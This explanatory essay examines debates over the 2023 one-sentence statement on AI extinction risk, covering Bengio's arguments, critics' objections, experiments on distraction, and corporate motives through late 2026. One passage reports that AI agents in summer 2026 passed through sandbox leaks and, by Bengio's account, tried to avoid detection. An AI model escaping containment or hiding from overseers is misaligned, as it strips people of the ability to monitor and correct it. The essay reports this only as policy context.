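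That same month, Bengio (2023) wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that such disagreement shows at least "great uncertainty", and that the stakes are high enough to make this reason for more research. A weighted average of the two men's figures supports him, since trusting LeCun nine times as much as Bengio still gives a risk of about 2 percent. But averaging favours whoever gives the biggest number, so the result is only as credible as the reasons for taking that person seriously.

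LeCun hadn't changed his mind by October 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he blamed the incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed computing environments where developers test their systems. He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents. But the leaks don't explain why the agents went through them or tried, as Bengio says they did, to avoid detection.

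Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a low risk for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect AI to improve partly through real-world data, which is slow and expensive to gather, so a sudden leap is very unlikely, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. This directly challenges Bengio, who worries most about such a leap. Their argument works well for robots and medicine but is weaker for AI research, because an AI can write and test new software entirely within a data centre.

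### Is it urgent?

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. If the signatories thought that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and the researchers should call for such systems to be eliminated. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, other risks should come first, including people who use AI maliciously.

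It is fair to expect consistency from a company leader who signed the statement and kept building AI. That demand has less force against Bengio, who had already called for a halt to the largest training runs. He also rejects the idea that a danger can wait if it isn't imminent. Societies prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, because developing vaccines and building hospitals takes years. He thinks treaties and safety research take years too. This is the strongest part of the comparison with pandemics, although governments have seen many pandemics and can estimate how often they occur.

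Richards and colleagues object that arguments from the size of the harm resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning extinction would take priority over everything else. They point out that people don't reason this way about asteroids, which get relatively little funding because a large impact is so improbable.

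The comparison with Pascal's wager is a good objection to anyone who calls extinction infinitely bad. But Bengio doesn't have to claim that, because even a small chance of losing eight billion people is a very large expected loss. If the chance were about one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and many other problems would deserve more attention. The objection therefore works against Bengio only if the probability is tiny, which is disputed.

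### Would the same controls work?

Since 2023, Bengio has used nuclear technology as a model for controlling AI. In the FAQ he suggested that neutral international organisations control the most powerful systems, as "a combination of IAEA and CERN for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world, and CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together. The organisations would develop safe AI, partly to defend against rogue systems, and would keep the code secret. A committee would make the most important decisions so that no single person could.

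In October 2023, Bengio called for a "humanity defense organization" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*. He said in the interview that regulation could make a catastrophe less likely, delay it or reduce the damage, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. He also warned about power becoming concentrated in a few companies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he proposed an international network of laboratories to do the defensive research.

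Bengio says AI is more dangerous than the bomb in one respect, because software is so easy to copy. But that also makes AI harder to control, which is a problem for the nuclear model. Inspectors can measure uranium and count missiles, but a trained AI model is a file that fits on a few disks. The large data centres that train the most advanced models are easier to find, so governments could probably monitor new training much better than they could recall a model that had already leaked.

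AI also has far more uses than a weapon. A treaty that limits warheads deprives the public of very little, but limits on AI could restrict useful work such as diagnosing cancer and writing software. Richards and colleagues doubt that most AI researchers want controls like those on nuclear weapons research, and they warn that limits on releasing models openly could hinder transparency and help monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the likely targets. They suggest regulating laboratories that synthesise viruses and keeping power plants off the internet, according to Understanding AI.

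Bengio also supports some measures to protect the targets of an attack, such as making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering. He would leave most specialised AI alone and limit access only to powerful general systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Protecting the targets works best where an attacker has to go through a few known places, such as the companies that make DNA, and less well against an AI that persuades millions of people or attacks thousands of computer networks at once.

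By September 2026 Bengio was asking for rules closer to ordinary industrial regulation, though he still told AFP that AI was an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons", which called for treaties and democratic safeguards. In his speech to the UN Security Council a week later, he proposed licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release, report every security incident and carry liability insurance. These industries make useful products that can also kill people, so they are better models for AI than nuclear weapons are. Licensing still needs governments that are willing to act. The week before the speech, Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", while the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said she would invite the largest AI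 companies to talks, The Korea Times reported.

Bengio and his critics agree on one difference between AI and pandemics or nuclear war. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the future of AI is perhaps more within our collective control than those dangers are, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted to build "god-like" AI. Bengio told the Security Council that the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature" and that everyone should have a say in decisions that affect everyone.

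## Did the warning distract from present harms or serve the companies that signed it?

Critics made two charges against the statement within days of its release. Some said that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and wrongful arrests. Others said the warning suited the companies whose leaders had signed it. Many critics believed both, but either charge could be true without the other. For example, even a sincere warning could draw attention away from other problems.

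### Petty's complaint and Bengio's answer

Bengio explained on Democracy Now! on 1 June 2023 why he had signed the statement. Another guest was Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism and sexism in AI. She said that police were using face recognition to target protesters and had arrested innocent people because of it, including in two prominent cases that started in Detroit. In one, officers arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter.

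Petty also complained that women such as Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Timnit Gebru had warned of these harms for years, while the "mostly white men" now talking about future risks ignored them. Gebru had helped to lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In March 2023 she and three of her co-authors on that paper responded to the pause letter, arguing that the harm was already happening and came from the people and companies who deploy AI.

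Bengio called the accusations "just false". He had worked on the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, which centres on ethics and social injustice, and had set up a department at Mila devoted to human rights. He added that nobody has to choose between fighting cancer and fighting heart disease, and that new regulation would help with every kind of AI risk.

This answers the charge that Bengio himself had ignored present harms, but not Petty's complaint that famous men get attention for warnings when women with less power do not. His record also can't show how the statement affected other people's priorities. The medical comparison is weaker than he wanted, because research on cancer and research on heart disease do compete for money when the budget is fixed.

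Petty and Bengio disagreed less than this suggests. Petty ended by saying she had not meant to attack Bengio's work and agreed that they should collaborate. Later that month, in his FAQ, Bengio recommended a book by Ruha Benjamin, another of the women Petty had named, and listed the concentration of AI expertise among a small group of mostly white men as a harm in itself.

Nature's editors took a harder line that June, telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and writing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price quotes and disputes this passage in *Big bang, low bar*. The same month, Human Rights Watch reported that an algorithm in a cash-aid programme in Jordan, which the World Bank helped to fund, was ranking families by poverty and excluding some who were going hungry. Critics such as Nature's editors wanted governments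 to deal with problems like this one, which a government can fix now without taking a view on superhuman AI.

In his FAQ, Bengio answers the objection that the warning distracts from present harms by asking whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He also claims, more boldly, that the attention to extinction was speeding up regulation and so helping with present harms "more than any other previous attempt". He and his critics therefore disagreed about whether that attention helped or hindered work on present harms, which researchers can at least partly test.

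### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

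Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for present harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first study. The third study found a smaller rise that could easily have been chance. If the objection were right about ordinary readers, concern about present harms should have fallen.

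In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third study, which was larger, did not repeat the finding. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People in every group of that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

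These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read the headlines once, not over months of coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could report more worry about one without reporting less about another, whereas a minister with an hour for AI policy has to choose which dangers to address. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result for individuals but considers the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

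Grants offer a rough check on whether the warning drew money away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave Petty's organisation $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave Gebru's new research institute a slightly larger grant than before, over a shorter period. So at least one major supporter kept funding these groups, though they might have raised even more without the talk of extinction, and foundations often plan grants months ahead.

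### What governments did with the sentence

Politicians had begun to discuss extinction before the statement appeared. Lazar and colleagues noted on the day of its release that 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. So the statement was not solely responsible for what followed.

Still, leaders responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the warning very carefully. When asked about it, the White House press secretary said that society had to reduce AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities, a general remark that could apply to any technology. On 12 June, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the world to take the scientists seriously while speaking at the launch of a policy paper on online disinformation, which is a present harm. He said they had put AI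 on a par with nuclear war, a comparison the statement had avoided.

In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read out the full one-sentence statement and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. But she also pointed to the EU's AI Act as the basis for regulation. The European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, and much of it concerns uses such as hiring and policing.

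These leaders could quote the sentence without acting on it, so their actions are better evidence of their priorities. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. This fits Bengio's view that concern about one kind of risk can help with the others. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed both sets of measures.

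Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after Biden's order, is better evidence for the distraction objection. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while democracy, human rights and fairness had to share the fourth. The organisers argued that existing bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it gave the less powerful victims of AI a smaller part of a very prominent meeting. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

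### What the public thought

The research group Rethink Priorities showed the statement to about 2,400 American adults in the first days of June 2023 and estimated that 59 percent of the American public agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. In the same poll, far more people chose nuclear war than AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. These answers are consistent, because the statement doesn't rank the dangers.

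SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults surveyed wanted efforts to build superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until someone proves it safe. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey in October 2025, campaigns for such a ban. The figure combines two policies, so it doesn't show that 64 percent wanted a permanent ban.

People can also agree with a pollster without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, the extinction message struggles to hold the public's attention and is unlikely to draw it away from present harms. It might still influence a small number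 of officials and donors.

### How a warning could help a company

The second charge was that the companies stood to gain from the warning. A claim that AI could end humanity implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which is useful to a company seeking investors and customers. In March 2023 Brian Merchant had argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI start-ups wanted people to be afraid, because a business that fears the technology will also fear being left behind without it. An essay in Undark called doomsaying "great marketing."

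The essay gave another reason for suspicion, which connects the two charges. It argued that a company could respond to extinction risk with workshops, vague papers and donations to friendly laboratories, which would be far cheaper than dealing with lost jobs, inequality and environmental damage.

Regulation could help the companies too. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2023) pointed out that the statement came after several weeks of public calls for limited regulation by executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Suppose that tests and lawyers for one of the licences Altman favoured cost $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company might then welcome a rule that its rivals could not afford to comply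 with.

Some critics also thought it was self-serving to leave out a call for a pause. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who wrote that a pause would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead. She wrote that the statement instead lobbied policymakers to focus on reducing risk, while OpenAI was paying for experiments in how the public might steer AI.

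Bengio answers the charge in his FAQ by noting that more than 100 professors signed. This is a fair reply to the claim that the companies invented the fear, since most professors would gain little from a licensing system, and Bengio had also signed the pause letter, which OpenAI's leaders opposed. But the professors' signatures don't show why the executives signed, and a company can benefit from a sincere warning.

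He takes the danger of regulation more seriously. The FAQ warns against rules that would "magnify an already unfair concentration of power", and in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, his essay for the Journal of Democracy, he conceded that licensing can concentrate power. His proposals since then have included licences, so this problem applies to him as much as to Altman. Whether licensing is worth that risk depends on details such as who pays for the tests and how large a model has to be before the rules apply.

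*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment than the marketing argument does: ChatGPT impressed people and attracted investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. In that case, the warnings were a result of the boom. The paper accepts, however, that executives could distract from present harms if they resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

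### What the executives signed later

An executive who wanted credit for warning about AI without having to act on it would sign a statement that required nothing of their company, but not a call for a halt. In October 2025 Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. By November, fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of the three companies' leaders had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Of the eight companies it covered, the Chinese developer z.AI was the only one whose chief executive had signed.

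This is what we would expect if the charge were true, but also if the leaders feared extinction and thought that a ban would fail, or that a careful company should get to superintelligence before a careless one. Some leaders have since gone further than the 2023 statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist were among more than 1,200 AI company employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The request didn't commit any company to slow down.

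The suspicion that companies use fear to shut out rivals fits some companies better than others. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, compete with the paid services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That same month OpenAI and Google joined an open letter urging Washington not to restrict these models, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. The companies' critics can have commercial interests too. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French AI company that competes with the companies he criticised. In September he argued that the safety debate was hiding failures in how developers build and release powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

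### Bengio turns to the companies' employees

By October 2026 Bengio himself was making part of the case against the executives. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he told "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" that it was time to leave. Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that he found very similar to his own. But he wrote that they and Demis Hassabis had often spoken about the risk and had "not done enough to address it", and that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

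Bengio agrees with how these three fellow signatories describe the danger, but he faults them for acting as if they had no choice. He rejects their argument that someone less responsible, whether in China or at another American company, would otherwise develop the technology first.

It is less clear that his advice would make anyone safer. If every cautious researcher left, the companies might keep building with fewer people inside to object. Bengio admits that employees have better information and more resources than outsiders, and he says he isn't judging those who stay. He also has an interest in their leaving, because his nonprofit, LawZero, needs researchers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and the letter says LawZero lacks time and "people like you".

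### The organisers of the 2023 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, another short text for people to sign. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. CAIS had welcomed Amodei's signature in 2023, but it was now making much the same charge against Anthropic that critics had made against its own statement.

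According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, CAIS objected that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and, in February, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. CAIS was accusing Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, whereas the 2023 critics had mostly feared that companies would ask for too much of the wrong kind. Either too little regulation or too much of the wrong kind could benefit a company that is ahead of its competitors.

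The signatories included people from both sides of the earlier argument. Dan Hendrycks and David Krueger, who had started the 2023 statement, both signed. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement behind the statement, and Rumman Chowdhury, best known for work on bias and other present harms, also signed. They could agree about Anthropic without agreeing on whether AI is likely to cause extinction.

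Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Its prospectus had told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't simply an advertisement. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from the share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

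Bengio was not on the list of signatories on 18 November, though Krueger and another Mila researcher, Adam Oberman, were. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the list had grown to more than 1,000 names by 24 November. Bengio's October letter had criticised the leaders of three companies, while the new statement singled out one.
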